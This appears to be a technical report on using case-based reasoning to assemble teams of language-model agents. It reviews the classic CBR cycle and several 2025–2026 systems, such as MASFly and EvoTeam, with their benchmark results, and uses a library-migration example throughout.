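# Building AI agent teams from past successes: what case-based reasoning predicts will go wrong

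## How case-based reasoning works and what it assumes

Case-based reasoning (CBR) solves a new problem by retrieving a similar past problem and adapting its solution. AI researchers have worked on it since the early 1980s, in fields such as medical diagnosis, law and engineering design. More recently, developers have applied it to language models, and some systems now use it to decide which group of models should work on a task. Such a system stores cases from its own past runs in a repository. When a new task arrives, it searches the repository for a team that did well on a similar task.

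Suppose a software company's system is asked to move the billing service from version 4 of a library to version 5. A library that a program relies on is called a dependency, and a new version often breaks the code that uses it. The system searches its repository and finds that a team of four made the same upgrade to the customer portal last week. One member read the release notes and listed what would break, two edited the code, and one ran the tests and sent failures back to the editors. The tests passed, so the system starts a team for the billing service with the same four roles and the same rules about who hands work to whom.

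Each member of that team is an agent, which is a language model with a role, instructions and often tools (a code editor, a search engine) that acts over several steps instead of answering once. The underlying language model is called the backbone model, and all four agents may share one and differ only in their instructions. An orchestrator is the component that splits the task, picks the agents and assigns the work. The topology is the graph of which agents exchange information and in what order. The migration team's topology contains a loop because the tester sends failures back.

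Team designs vary widely. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) lists many coding teams, including Self-Collaboration, whose planning, coding and checking roles work in a fixed cycle. In another, BOAD, an orchestrator delegates to agents that locate, edit and validate code, in a hierarchy that adapts to the job. Engineers first configured the prompts, tools, roles and communication rules of such teams by hand. According to *MAS²* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the field then moved quickly towards automating that work. One way to automate it is to look up past teams, as *MAS-on-the-Fly* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) does with a repository of successful collaboration patterns that the system builds for itself.

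### The four-step cycle

*Case-based reasoning* (Watson and Marir, 1994) traces the first CBR programs to Roger Schank's group at Yale University. Janet Kolodner built the earliest, CYRUS, which stored the travels and meetings of former US Secretary of State Cyrus Vance as cases. CBR's practical appeal was that people who already had records of past problems didn't have to extract rules from experts, which was slow and unreliable. Watson and Marir say a case typically holds a problem, its solution and the outcome. In a repository of teams, a case would hold the task, the team that worked on it, and whether the work succeeded.

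*Case-Based Reasoning* (Aamodt and Plaza, 1994) gave the field its standard description, a cycle of four steps. The table shows each step with its counterpart in the migration example.

| Step | In Aamodt and Plaza's cycle | In team assembly |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve | Find the most similar past case or cases | Compare the billing request with stored tasks and fetch the portal team |
| Reuse | Combine the old case with the new problem to propose a solution | Set up the portal team's roles and handoffs, changed where the billing service differs |
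| Revise | Test the proposed solution and repair it if it fails | Run the team, check the migrated service, fix what broke |
| Retain | Store what is likely to help later | Decide whether the run enters the repository, and record it |

Writers use different terms for the middle of the cycle. Aamodt and Plaza treat adaptation, which means changing an old solution to fit a new problem, as part of reuse, and they keep "revise" for testing and repair. Watson and Marir treat revision and adaptation as the same thing. A builder should keep adaptation separate from testing and repair, because a system can do one and skip the other. It might tailor a team before the run and never check the result, or copy a past team unchanged and test the result thoroughly.

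The retain step also covers failures. Aamodt and Plaza want the system to identify why an attempt failed and remember the reason, so that it doesn't repeat the mistake. Leake (1996), in *CBR in Context*, also counts a plan that succeeds beyond expectation as a failure of prediction that the system can learn from. A repository that holds only successful teams therefore departs from standard case-based reasoning.

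Watson and Marir observed in 1994 that the cycle rarely ran without human intervention. Many tools retrieved an old case and left its adaptation to whoever managed the case base. Leake explains that automatic adaptation usually needed hand-written rules, which required a theory of the domain, and developers had often chosen CBR because they lacked one. Many therefore dropped automatic adaptation and built programs that retrieved a case and proposed it to a user. An agent system that runs the whole cycle unattended has no user to notice a poor match.

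Watson (1999) argued that CBR is a methodology, a set of principles for solving problems, rather than a particular technology. The four steps don't depend on how a program computes similarity or what adapts the old solution. Any system that retrieves and reuses past solutions therefore relies on the assumptions that make retrieval and reuse sensible, so this older literature can be used to judge systems built in 2026.

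### Two assumptions about the world

According to Leake, case-based reasoning assumes that similar problems have similar solutions and that the kinds of problem a reasoner meets tend to recur. In *When Experience is Wrong* (1999), Leake and Wilson called these assumptions problem-solution regularity and problem-distribution regularity, and worked out how to measure each.

Problem-solution regularity can fail in the migration example even though the two requests are worded almost identically. Suppose the customer portal only needed some functions renamed, but the version 5 change that matters for billing is how the library rounds currency. The billing job then needs an agent that compares old and new invoices, which last week's team lacks. That team's tests may well pass even though the invoices are wrong. Leake and Wilson's example is a route planner that ignores the direction of travel when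 it looks up old routes. It works well until someone asks for a route through an area full of one-way streets.

Problem-distribution regularity fails when the work changes. For example, a company might finish its migrations and then need to find out why a server stops responding every night. Its repository holds thirty migration teams and nothing on diagnosing faults, so a system that always returns the nearest match will return a migration team.

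Leake and Wilson's measures rest on a distinction between two distances. The problem distance, $PDist$, is what the system computes when it compares a new problem with a stored one. The real distance, $RDist$, measures how far a stored solution is from what the new problem needs, by whatever standard the evaluator picks, for instance the time it takes to adapt it. The system itself need not have any access to $RDist$. Now let $p_k$ be a new problem and $B_k$ the repository at that moment. Call $CCP$ the set of cases in $B_k$ with the smallest problem distance to $p_k$, and $RCC$ the set of cases whose real distance is within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of the best available. Then

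$$SimPrecision(p_k) = \frac{|CCP \cap RCC|}{|CCP|}$$

is the chance that a case which looks closest is also about as useful as any in the store. Problem-solution regularity is the average of this figure over all the problems the system meets. Problem-distribution regularity is the share of those $n$ problems that have some stored case within a chosen distance $\delta$:

$$ProbDistReg = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\min_{c \in B_k} PDist(p_k, c) < \delta\right]$$

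A builder needs both, as a hypothetical example illustrates. Twenty requests arrive, and for eighteen of them the repository contains a task within the limit, so problem-distribution regularity is 0.9. Someone then tries every stored team on every request and finds that the top match was among the best choices only eight times, so problem-solution regularity is 0.4. The repository looks well stocked but usually supplies the wrong team. The high first score doesn't rule this out, because it is calculated with the system's own distance measure, which is at fault here.

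Problem-distribution regularity takes almost no extra computation, because it comes from ordinary retrieval. Problem-solution regularity takes much more, because it requires knowing which case should have been retrieved. For agent teams, that could mean running every stored team on the new task. Leake and Wilson suggest doing such calculations offline. They also describe a method that takes less computation, from a program called ROBBIE, which solved the problem first and then searched its memory again using the finished solution. If a different case was closer to that solution, the original retrieval had picked badly. The same check ought to work for agent teams, by comparing the team as it stood at the end of a successful run, after all repairs, with every team in the store.

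López de Mántaras, McSherry and colleagues report in *Retrieval, reuse, revision, and retention in case-based reasoning* that experience in many real domains supports the assumption that similar problems have similar solutions, and that Boi Faltings has proved it holds on average in simple scenarios. An average result doesn't guarantee that the assumption will hold for a single task, such as migrating one billing service. The review also notes that several researchers doubt a related assumption, that the most similar case is the easiest to adapt.

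Leake and Wilson illustrate problem-distribution regularity with a small experiment. Their program predicted tuition fees from records of 1,302 American colleges while simulated inflation made the stored prices outdated. In a representative trial, prices rose 2 percent a year for 15 years, and the program received five queries a year. Without learning, its predictions were off by 18 percent on average. Storing each new case reduced the error only to 17 percent when the queries came from randomly chosen colleges, but to 13 percent when they came from a group of similar colleges, so that new queries resembled earlier ones. The individual runs with case learning fluctuated a lot, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

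### From earlier agent systems to language models

Researchers combined CBR with multi-agent systems well before agents ran on language models. *Maintenance of distributed case-based reasoning systems in a multi-agent system* (Reuss and Althoff, 2014) described a design for travel medicine in which a coordination agent splits a query into parts, passes each to an agent that covers one topic, and combines the answers. Each topic agent could have its own case base. The design called for nine more agents to maintain one such case base, and a human engineer still had to approve their maintenance plan. An earlier game-playing system by Héctor Muñoz-Avila and colleagues used one case base to predict what should happen in a given state and another to choose new goals when something else happened. In both systems, the cases stored knowledge about the domain rather than the team itself for reuse.

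*Review of Case-Based Reasoning for LLM Agents* (Hatalis, Christou and Kondapalli, 2025) restates the cycle for language models. A case gains a fourth part, metadata such as its date and origin. Retrieval compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and returns every case whose similarity is above a threshold. The language model then adapts the retrieved cases to the new problem. A new case enters the library only if its estimated usefulness, given the cases already there, passes a second threshold. This is more a proposed design than a finding, but it shows how directly the old terms apply to language models. The framing is still current. For example, *Towards Persistent Case-Based Memory for Autonomous Data Science* (2026) adds a CBR memory to a data-science agent.

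The fullest working example is *Memento* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a system that answers research questions. Its two main components are a planner, which breaks the question into subtasks, and an executor, which carries them out with search and other tools. Each case records a task, the plan and whether it succeeded, and the system keeps failures as well as successes. For a new question, it retrieves a few cases and adds them to the planner's prompt. One version retrieves cases by text similarity. Another trains a small network to estimate the probability that a given case will lead to a correct answer, which amounts to replacing $PDist$ with a learned estimate of $RDist$.

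Their results are encouraging but need careful interpretation. Adding the case memory raised the score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, from 17.4 to 24.4 percent, and on the factual test SimpleQA from 89.7 to 95.0 percent. It also raised scores by 4.7 to 9.6 points on three question sets that had contributed no cases. The benefit was smaller in a test over five rounds of learning. Accuracy rose from 79.84 to 84.85 percent with retrieval by similarity and from 80.46 to 85.44 percent with the learned retriever, but the same system without case memory also rose, from 78.65 to 84.47 percent. By the fifth round, the memory added less than one point with either retriever. Zhou and colleagues point out that the case bank filled up quickly because it had only about 3,000 training questions to draw on. A rising curve is evidence that a repository helps only when compared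 with the curve for the same system without it.

### What the older field predicts

Put together, the cycle and its two assumptions yield six predictions about a repository of agent teams:

1. The store will be biased, because a system that admits only the runs it labels successful will collect familiar tasks and some false successes, and will keep no warnings.
2. Similarity will mislead, because the past task that reads most like the new one will often not be the one whose team suits it.
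3. Copying without adaptation will fail wherever the new task differs from the old one in a way that matters to the team.
4. Growth will turn harmful once extra cases cost more to search and read than they contribute, which the CBR literature calls the utility problem.
5. Stored teams will drift out of date as tasks, models and tools change, although nothing in the repository looks different.
6. The repository will over-fit to past tasks, so that gains on familiar work shrink on held-out tasks, meaning test tasks that played no part in filling it.

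The evidence that drift, growth and over-fitting cause problems is not equally strong. Drift had practical consequences early on, and Leake and Wilson cite the developers of a loan-underwriting system who rejected CBR because the task kept changing. Growth was also a concern, since *Maintaining Case-Based Reasoners* (Wilson and Leake, 2001) found that most CBR systems simply added every new case. It distinguishes a system's competence, the range of problems it can solve, from its speed, and a growing store can improve one while damaging the other. Over-fitting is more of an inference from problem-distribution regularity, and the *Memento* gains on unfamiliar question sets already count somewhat against the strongest version of that inference.

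### Where language-model agents differ

Three features of language-model agents could break the analogy. One is that a language model can ignore a precedent or rework it. In an older system the retrieved solution was the starting material, and if no adaptation rule applied, the system was stuck with it. Zhou and colleagues write their agent's behaviour as

$$\pi(a \mid s, M) = \sum_{c \in M} \mu(c \mid s, M)\, p_{LLM}(a \mid s, c)$$

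where $\mu$ is the probability of retrieving case $c$ from memory $M$ in situation $s$, and $p_{LLM}$ is the probability that the model then takes action $a$. Everything depends on how strongly that last term responds to $c$. If it responds weakly, a misleading precedent does little harm and a good one does little good. If the model follows whatever is in its prompt, the old predictions about similarity and copying apply in full. Which of these happens is a matter for experiment, and the answer may change from one backbone model to the next. For an evaluator the awkward consequence is that a capable model can hide a bad retriever, since the final score stays high while the repository contributes nothing.

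Older work worried mainly about search time. An agent system also has to search, but each retrieved case then takes up room in the model's context, the text it can take into account at once, and the operator pays for those tokens on each call. Zhou and colleagues varied the number of retrieved cases given to the planner on seven question-answering sets. With no cases, the average F1 score, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, was 59.9. It rose to 63.6 with one case and 64.5 with four, then slipped to 63.9 with sixteen and stayed there with thirty-two. Most of the benefit came from the first case. The later decline is small enough to be chance, but 28 extra cases that add nothing still cost money, and hard tasks already have long prompts. On a sample from the GAIA benchmark, the hardest questions used about 121,000 input tokens each, against 26,000 for the easiest. The utility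 problem was originally about the number of cases in the repository, which this experiment did not vary.

The difference most likely to make matters worse is in the judge, meaning whatever labels a run a success or a failure. Leake and Wilson's definitions assume that every problem is stored with its correct solution, supplied from outside if the system got it wrong. Aamodt and Plaza expected solutions to be tested in the real world or checked by a teacher. Even under those conditions, the undated university lecture notes *Engineering CBR systems* warn that cases with wrong conclusions progressively degrade a case base. The notes describe the usual remedy as keeping new cases in a separate file until an expert has judged them. In agent systems the judge is often another language model. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to score part of their results, but it had a reference answer to compare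 against, which makes the job much easier than judging a billing migration, where there is none. If the judge accepts the migrated service because the tests ran and the final message sounded confident, the team that broke the invoices enters the repository as a success, and the system will offer that team for the next service that requires version 5.

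## What a stored team pattern contains

Once the customer portal runs on version 5, the system has to record something about the team that upgraded it. It could keep the full log of every message, tool call and test result, a page listing the four roles and who handed work to whom, or one line of advice, such as "give library upgrades a separate tester". Each of these records would lead to a different team for the billing service.

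A builder first chooses what to store about each past team, and that choice limits the later ones. A retriever can compare only what the records contain, and a model can adapt only the parts of an old team that it is given. Recent systems store very different things, from verbatim pieces of old runs to general advice with no cases attached.

### Pieces of past runs

*Cross-Task Experiential Learning on LLM-based Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) introduces MAEL, a system in which each agent keeps its own pool of past steps. Each entry holds the input $s$ that the agent received, the output it produced and a reward $r$ for the step. The agents split a task between them, solve the parts, criticise the results and combine them. A solution's reward is based on its quality, a criticism's on how much the solution improved afterwards, and a decision to split the task receives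 the average score of the parts.

When a new step $s_t$ comes up, the agent ranks each entry $j$ in its pool by

$$\alpha \cdot similarity(s_t, s_j) + (1-\alpha)\cdot r_j$$

with $\alpha = 0.5$, and adds the top entry to its prompt as a worked example. The entries change how the members work and leave the team's structure alone. In the migration example, the new tester would see how last week's tester reported a failure, but nothing in any pool would prompt the system to add an agent that compares invoices.

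Li and colleagues filled the pools from 30 training tasks per test set. They compared a team without experience, a team that followed one past run throughout, and a team that retrieved a fresh example at each step. The table gives the scores in percent.

| Test set | No experience | One past run throughout | Fresh example at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRDD (software projects) | 67.2 | 71.9 | 76.4 |
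| HumanEval (short programs) | 76.7 | 90.0 | 86.7 |
| CommonGen-Hard (sentences from given concepts) | 34.5 | 46.5 | 42.8 |
| GSM (school mathematics) | 70.0 | 60.0 | 50.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 80.0 | 80.0 | 76.7 |

Li and colleagues suggest that experience helped where tasks share parts. An expense manager and a library lending system, for example, both need user accounts and an interface. Mathematics problems overlap less, and there the example may have been a distraction. The evidence is thin, though. The scores on HumanEval, GSM and MMLU are all multiples of 3.33, so each test probably had about thirty questions, and the drop from 70 to 60 would be three of them. The underlying model was GPT-3.5, and an irrelevant example may have hurt its performance more than it would hurt a current model's.

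If only individual agents receive memories, the orchestrator that designs their work has none to draw on. Han, Couturier and colleagues (2026) therefore store two kinds of memory in *LEGOMem*. They ran a team of agents on 148 office tasks, such as updating spreadsheets and sending emails, and kept the 93 successful runs. A model turned each log into a full-task memory, which holds the task, the plan, what each agent did, the final answer and a short reflection. From these they extracted 250 subtask memories, each with one agent's tool calls and their results. For a new task, the orchestrator receives five full-task memories and each agent three subtask memories.

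They then removed memories from one place at a time and tested the team on 152 other tasks from the same benchmark. The table shows the percentage of tasks the team solved, averaged over three runs.

| Who receives memories | GPT-4o throughout | GPT-4o orchestrator, GPT-4o-mini agents |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator and agents | 58.4 | 48.0 |
| Orchestrator only | 53.3 | 47.6 |
| Agents only | 49.8 | 35.3 |
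| Nobody | 45.8 | 35.3 |

Memory helped most in the orchestrator. In the mixed team, the orchestrator's memory accounted for nearly all of the gain, and giving memories only to the smaller agents produced no gain. This was partly because the system took the agents' memories from past tasks that resembled the new task as a whole, and similar tasks can break down into different subtasks. When the system searched separately for each subtask as it arose, the agents-only score in the mixed team rose to 40.4 percent.

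This is a reason for builders to store how a team planned and divided its work before storing how each member did its job. It doesn't prove that organisation alone is enough, because the orchestrator's memories also described what the agents had done. In one of Han and colleagues' examples, which asked for the earliest email, the team without memory read one message and stopped, while the team with memory read them all and compared the dates. The second approach combines a better plan with a better way to use the email tool.

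### Whole teams as written procedures

MASFly, the system that Liu and colleagues describe in *MAS-on-the-Fly*, stores the organisation directly. Each entry in its repository is a case

$$C_i = (Q_i, N_i, S_i)$$

where $Q_i$ is the original request, $N_i$ is a model's analysis of what the request needs, and $S_i$ is a standard operating procedure for a team. The procedure gives every agent a name, a responsibility, detailed instructions and a list of tools. It also contains a directed graph of who sends work to whom, with a description in words.

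One stored procedure for programming tasks has three agents. A programming expert writes the code, and a test analyst writes more tests and runs them in a terminal. If a test fails, the analyst sends the code back with an explanation; otherwise an answer agent delivers it. This team is close to the portal team, including its loop, but has no agent to read release notes. The procedure doesn't refer to a particular program, so the system could start it on almost any coding request.

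Liu and colleagues also print a procedure for research questions, and it contains a small defect. Its team consists of a planner, a web searcher and a summariser, but the searcher is instructed to read the request from "PlanAgent" and pass its findings to "AnswerAgent", and the team has no agents with those names. A capable model will probably work out which agents are meant, but a program that routes messages by name may not. A builder should therefore check that every agent, tool and file mentioned in a stored procedure exists.

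MASFly fills its repository with procedures built from labelled training tasks, for which the correct outcome is known. It used 66 tasks from five benchmarks, including 20 travel-planning tasks and 10 research questions. For tasks with many tools, Liu and colleagues prompted the model to create varied roles, each responsible for different tools. For programming tasks, they had it start with a minimal team, often one agent, and add roles only when the answer was wrong. This avoids storing large teams for tasks that one agent can do.

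After a successful run, the model rewrites the team's instructions in general terms, borrowing useful wording from procedures it retrieved earlier, and stores the result. After a failed run, it identifies which agent made which mistake, revises the team and tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts. Lessons from failures go into a separate pool. A supervising agent called the Watcher consults that pool while a later team is working and can correct or replace an agent.

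MASFly therefore stores failures, as Aamodt and Plaza wanted, but doesn't pass them to the model that designs a new team. The final repository held fewer than 100 procedures, so Liu and colleagues needed no rule for deleting any. The repository stopped growing once testing began, because the system had no labels to learn from.

**How a case becomes a team.** When a request $Q$ arrives, a model first writes down its needs $N$. The system then scores every stored case:

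$$s(Q, C_i) = \lambda \cdot Sim(Q, Q_i) + (1-\lambda)\cdot Sim(N, N_i)$$

Here $Sim$ is the similarity of two embeddings, and Liu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.3 so that needs count for more than wording. Suppose the repository holds the portal upgrade and an older job in which a team checked invoices after a tax change. The billing request might have a wording similarity of 0.9 and a needs similarity of 0.5 with the portal job, and 0.4 and 0.8 with the invoice job. The portal team then scores $0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.62$, and the invoice team scores $0.3 \times 0.4 + 0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.68$. The invoice team is the right choice, but it ranks first only if the model's analysis, made before the work starts, includes the upgrade's effect on money. If the analysis just lists "read release notes, edit code, run tests", the portal team scores higher on both terms.

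The system takes the two best cases and gives their procedures to a model, which writes a new one for the current request:

$$OP = LLM(Q, N, \{S_i\}_{i=1}^{K}), \quad K=2$$

The model can combine the two, drop roles or add them. It produced a team of two for one easy programming problem and a team of four with tools for a harder one. It could well give the billing team an invoice checker if its prompt contained both the portal and the invoice procedures.

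MASFly's best-known result is a 61.7 percent success rate on TravelPlanner, a benchmark that requires a complete travel plan meeting both common-sense rules and firm requirements. The next best system, SwarmAgentic, reached 32.2 percent, a figure Liu and colleagues took from the SwarmAgentic paper. MetaGPT, a team with handwritten procedures, reached 13.3 percent. These results are from the easier of two modes, in which the benchmark supplies all the necessary information. When agents had to collect the information themselves with six tools, MASFly succeeded on 39.4 percent of tasks and the best rival, AgentSquare, on 13.3 percent.

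The lead was smaller elsewhere. On GAIA, whose questions require web searches and work with files, MASFly scored 39.5 percent and AgentSquare 35.0. On HumanEval, they scored 98.7 and 97.8, a difference of about one or two problems in 158. Those runs used Qwen3-235B as the backbone. With the much smaller Qwen3-32B, MASFly scored 11.1 percent on the harder TravelPlanner mode and AgentSquare 8.3, or 20 plans against 15, which suggests that a stored procedure helps less when the model is too weak to carry it out.

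Liu and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. The TravelPlanner columns give the percentage of individual rules or requirements that the plans satisfied in the harder mode, and the GAIA columns give the percentage of correct answers.

| Version | Common-sense rules | Firm requirements | GAIA level 1 | GAIA level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 85.3 | 49.5 | 46.3 | 41.5 |
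| Retrieval by needs only | 85.1 | 47.9 | 45.1 | 41.5 |
| Retrieval by wording only | 84.4 | 44.0 | 43.9 | 39.6 |
| One fixed procedure for all tasks | 80.8 | 40.9 | 41.4 | 35.8 |
| No stored procedures | 65.3 | 19.8 | 36.3 | 32.1 |
| No Watcher | 83.9 | 37.1 | 41.4 | 36.8 |

The row for one fixed procedure is the most useful to a builder. On TravelPlanner, stored procedures raised the share of firm requirements met by 29.7 points, and a single procedure used for every task achieved 21.1 points of that gain. Most of the benefit therefore came from having any sensible way to organise travel planning. On GAIA, where the questions vary more, one procedure achieved about half the gain or less. An evaluator who compares a repository only with a team designed from scratch will credit retrieval with gains that one good template could deliver, so the results should also include a row for the template.

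The GAIA scores in this table come from 41 test questions at level 1 and 53 at level 2, so the differences between retrieval methods at those levels amount to about one question. Three of the four scores without stored procedures match, to the decimal, the scores Liu and colleagues give for MetaGPT. That may be a coincidence, but it is a reason not to rely on the exact size of the gap between scores with and without stored procedures.

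### Teams that keep their own rules

A MASFly procedure mixes knowledge of who belongs in the team with knowledge of how the members should hand work to each other. *EvoTeam* (Cao, He and colleagues, 2026) stores the two separately, because handoff rules cause trouble in a team they don't suit. Cao, He and colleagues had tested an earlier system, Meta-Team, which keeps revising one shared team as it gains experience. Meta-Team did worse on a new kind of task after practising on other kinds than after practising only on the new kind.

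One of their traces shows how this can happen. While diagnosing faults, the earlier system had learned that the agent that reads files should report to the planner, which then gives the final answer. That is sensible when the job is to explain a fault. But if a team reuses the rule for a job that requires new code, it may report its findings and stop before any agent has written or tested the code.

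EvoTeam keeps a general pool of agents, each with skills that it takes from team to team, and a library of teams. A stored team $T$ has a description $d_T$ of the collaboration it supports, a roster $C_T$ of candidate members, and its own rules $R_T$. One team is for changes that affect several parts of a program. Its roster lists a context analyst, an implementer, an integrator and a verifier. Its description gives the division of work and states that the pattern is unnecessary for isolated edits or purely exploratory analysis.

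Each rule specifies a sender, a recipient, a trigger, and the information and evidence that the message must contain. One of the team's rules requires the handoff to the verifier to include a list of the affected interfaces and a summary of the changes. The verifier then has to report which tests it ran, and may not conclude that a program works just because it compiles. Agents treat the rules as guidance, so the sender looks for a rule that fits before a handoff but may pick none.

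A new request goes through the following steps.

1. A model called the selector reads the request and the descriptions in the library. It looks for a matching division of work, and its prompt states that a shared topic doesn't justify reuse. It may answer that no team fits.
2. If no team fits, a composer assembles a provisional roster from the general pool, with no rules.
3. A chairman, which is EvoTeam's orchestrator, recruits the members it needs from the roster and assigns their subtasks.
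4. After the run, other models revise the roster, the rules and the agents' skills where they see a reason to. They also decide whether a provisional team should enter the library.

The first step matters because MASFly has no equivalent and always retrieves its two nearest cases, however distant they are. EvoTeam's selector can reject every team in its library, though it may not do so at the right times.

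Matching on the division of work also lets a team handle tasks that look nothing alike. Cao and colleagues used the same stored team to add an escrow feature to a payment program, run a clearance promotion for an online shop, and repair a web tool after a database library changed. In each case, one agent established the constraints, another made the change, and a third checked it independently. The team succeeded all three times, although they picked these cases as illustrations.

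In the main experiment, EvoTeam learned from 116 shuffled tasks from four benchmarks. Cao and colleagues then froze it and tested it on 838 other tasks, with GPT-5.6-Luna as the backbone. It averaged 59.58, against 55.55 for Meta-Team. They also tested a version without rules, and one with neither rules nor stored teams. The benchmarks in the table are GAIA, LOCA-Bench (work in simulated shop, email and calendar applications) and the part of BeyondSWE in which agents adapt software to new versions of its dependencies.

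| Test set | Neither | Stored teams only | Stored teams and rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 61.00 | 67.00 | 77.00 |
| LOCA-Bench | 55.83 | 58.33 | 67.08 |
| BeyondSWE, dependency migration | 37.97 | 36.71 | 40.51 |

On GAIA, the stored teams added 6.00 points and the rules a further 10.00. On LOCA-Bench, they added 2.50 and 8.75. On both benchmarks, the rules for how members hand over their work helped more than the list of members. In the last row, which is this report's running example, the stored teams did slightly worse than no stored teams until they had their rules, although the gap is only about two tasks in 158. The rules didn't help on a test of restructuring code across files, where the system scored 66.40 without them and 65.65 with them.

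These results support storing rules, but they don't establish Cao and colleagues' central idea that each team needs its own set, because the ablation removes the rules altogether. A test of that idea would compare EvoTeam with a version that pools the same rules and offers them to every team. A builder who adopts the design could run this comparison fairly easily, since it means changing only which rules the agents see.

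### Handoff frequencies

A repository can also do without individual teams and keep only statistics about them. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *WorkflowOps*, record how often one agent's work went next to another. For agents $a_i$ and $a_j$, and a history $H$ of successful workflows, the matrix entry is

$$P_{ij} = \frac{count(a_i \to a_j \text{ in } H)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} count(a_i \to a_k \text{ in } H)}$$

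In words, $P_{ij}$ is the share of $a_i$'s handoffs that went to $a_j$.

Take three agents from the portal team: a reader of release notes, an editor and a tester. Suppose the history contains four successful runs. In two of them the work went from reader to editor to tester. In the third it followed the same path, but the tester found a fault and sent the work back to the editor, who fixed it and returned it to the tester. In the fourth no edits were needed, so the reader's notes went straight to the tester. The counts give this matrix:

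| From | To reader | To editor | To tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | 0 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| Editor | 0 | 0 | 4/4 = 1.00 |
| Tester | 0 | 1/1 = 1.00 | 0 |

The bottom row shows a weakness in the formula. The tester worked last in all four runs and sent work back only once, yet its entry for the editor is 1.00. The editor's entry for the tester is also 1.00, but it is based on four handoffs. The formula counts only handoffs, not the ends of runs, and a proportion doesn't show how many observations it is based on. A builder could fix both problems by adding an "end of run" column and storing the raw counts next to the proportions.

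WorkflowOps uses the matrix only after it has chosen the agents. A model splits the task into three to seven subtasks and lists the dependencies between them. The system gives each subtask to the agent whose description is most similar to it. It then uses the matrix to order agents that could work at the same time and to suggest extra links. If $P_{ij}$ is at least 0.3 and $a_i$'s subtask comes at an earlier stage than $a_j$'s, the system also passes $a_i$'s output to $a_j$. In the example, it would suggest a link from reader to editor but not from reader to tester. The system then deletes links that other links make redundant. The finished workflow can't contain a loop, so the tester can't send back faulty code, even though doing so helped make the portal team work.

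Cheng and colleagues built the matrix's initial "history" from about 65 synthetic workflows, not from real runs. The matrix covers 35 agents and has 1,225 entries, about 20 percent of which (roughly 245) are above zero. If the synthetic workflows were as long as the ones the system builds, they contained at most 390 handoffs, so the average non-zero entry rests on fewer than two. When no existing agent suits a subtask, the system creates one, and a model predicts the new agent's entries. In the main test this happened 3.5 times per task, in workflows that averaged 5.6 steps. Many of the probabilities that guided the system were therefore a model's predictions about which agents should work together.

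They can still be useful, and removing the matrix did lower the scores. But a model's general knowledge of how work is organised could explain a good part of the benefit. A builder can test this by filling one matrix from real runs and another from a model's guesses, then comparing the two on the same tasks.

### Lessons without cases

The most abstract record consists of advice. MANTA, by Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MANTA*, keeps a single document called the long-term playbook. A planner reads all of it before designing a team, so the system has no retrieval step that could pick the wrong case. The planner then chooses the number of agents and one of five arrangements: a lone agent, a coordinator with workers, a chain, a debate or a vote. (MANTA can also reorganise a team in the middle of a run, with the same playbook as a guide.)

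The playbook has three parts. The first contains standing principles, for instance that exactly one agent should take any action that changes something outside the system, such as sending an email or making a payment. The second explains how to match a team to a task. The third lists lessons from experience, which a model rewrites after every $N$ runs ($N = 12$ in the main experiments). The model is told to tie each lesson to general features of the task, cite the evidence and drop lessons that new runs contradict. It may refine the first two parts but not delete them.

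One lesson recommends voting for reasoning tasks that need no tools. Its evidence is that all 35 runs by voting teams of three or four were clean, while none of the six single-agent runs or the four runs by debating pairs were. A run is clean if an auditing model detected no sign of trouble in how the agents worked and the agents reached a firm consensus. The model that writes the playbook gets no data on whether answers were correct. Since the auditor can flag a team for having no separate checker, a single agent may be rated poorly however good its answers are, and such an error can then influence every team the planner designs.

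Huang and colleagues tested the playbook on 120 tasks from four benchmarks, with Gemma 4 as the backbone. The full system solved 71.7 percent of the tasks. It solved 66.7 percent without the playbook, a difference of six tasks, and 67.5 percent with a playbook that no longer received updates. The planner mattered more, since the score fell to 57.5 percent when every task started with the same coordinator and workers. Runs with the playbook used about 100,000 tokens on average, compared with about 78,000 without it.

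### What each choice gives up

The next table applies the six designs to the portal upgrade. The middle column shows what each system would probably store, and the last column shows something missing from that record that the billing service might need.

| System | What would remain of the portal upgrade | What the record would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| MAEL | Each agent's inputs and outputs, with scores | Why the team had a tester at all |
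| LEGOMem | The plan and the tool calls of each agent | Which parts of the plan mattered |
| MASFly | The request, its needs, four role descriptions and the handoff graph | The code changes and test results |
| EvoTeam | A roster for jobs that need editing and checking, and rules for its handoffs | The portal job itself |
| WorkflowOps | Slightly higher counts for a few handoffs | That the job was a library upgrade |
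| MANTA | Perhaps a sentence about separate testers | The team |

Detail helps most when the next task is nearly a repeat. Han and colleagues gave their agents the same 93 successful runs in three forms: complete logs, following an earlier method called Synapse; routines merged from groups of similar runs, following a method called Agent Workflow Memory; and LEGOMem's tidier records. With GPT-4o in every role, agents solved 58.1 percent of tasks using complete logs, 58.4 percent using LEGOMem's records, 48.0 percent using merged routines, and 45.8 percent without memory. The new tasks came from the same office benchmark as the stored ones, so detail should help there. Complete logs were less useful to a weaker model. With GPT-4o-mini in every role, agents solved 32.2 percent of tasks using complete logs and 38.2 percent using LEGOMem's records.

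Abstract records should transfer to a wider range of tasks, since they contain less that can fail to match. EvoTeam's use of one team for three unlike jobs suggests this, as does the small average gain Huang and colleagues found when they carried a playbook from one benchmark to another. But abstraction tends to remove the conditions under which the pattern worked. Suppose MASFly stored the portal team. Its model would rewrite the instructions in general terms and could drop the fact that version 5 only renamed some functions the portal used. That fact is why the team could manage without anyone checking amounts. Without it, the record would be a procedure for upgrading libraries that looks just as suitable for billing.

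MASFly keeps the original request and the analysis of its needs but, judging by its formula for building a team, uses them only to find the case. The model that writes the new procedure receives the old procedures without the tasks they came from, so nothing in its prompt shows that the portal was a simpler job. Including the old request and needs would add a few hundred tokens to that prompt. EvoTeam handles this better because its selector reads descriptions that include when a pattern is unnecessary. MANTA's lessons include the kind of task they apply to and how many runs support them. A single matrix of handoffs can't store such conditions.

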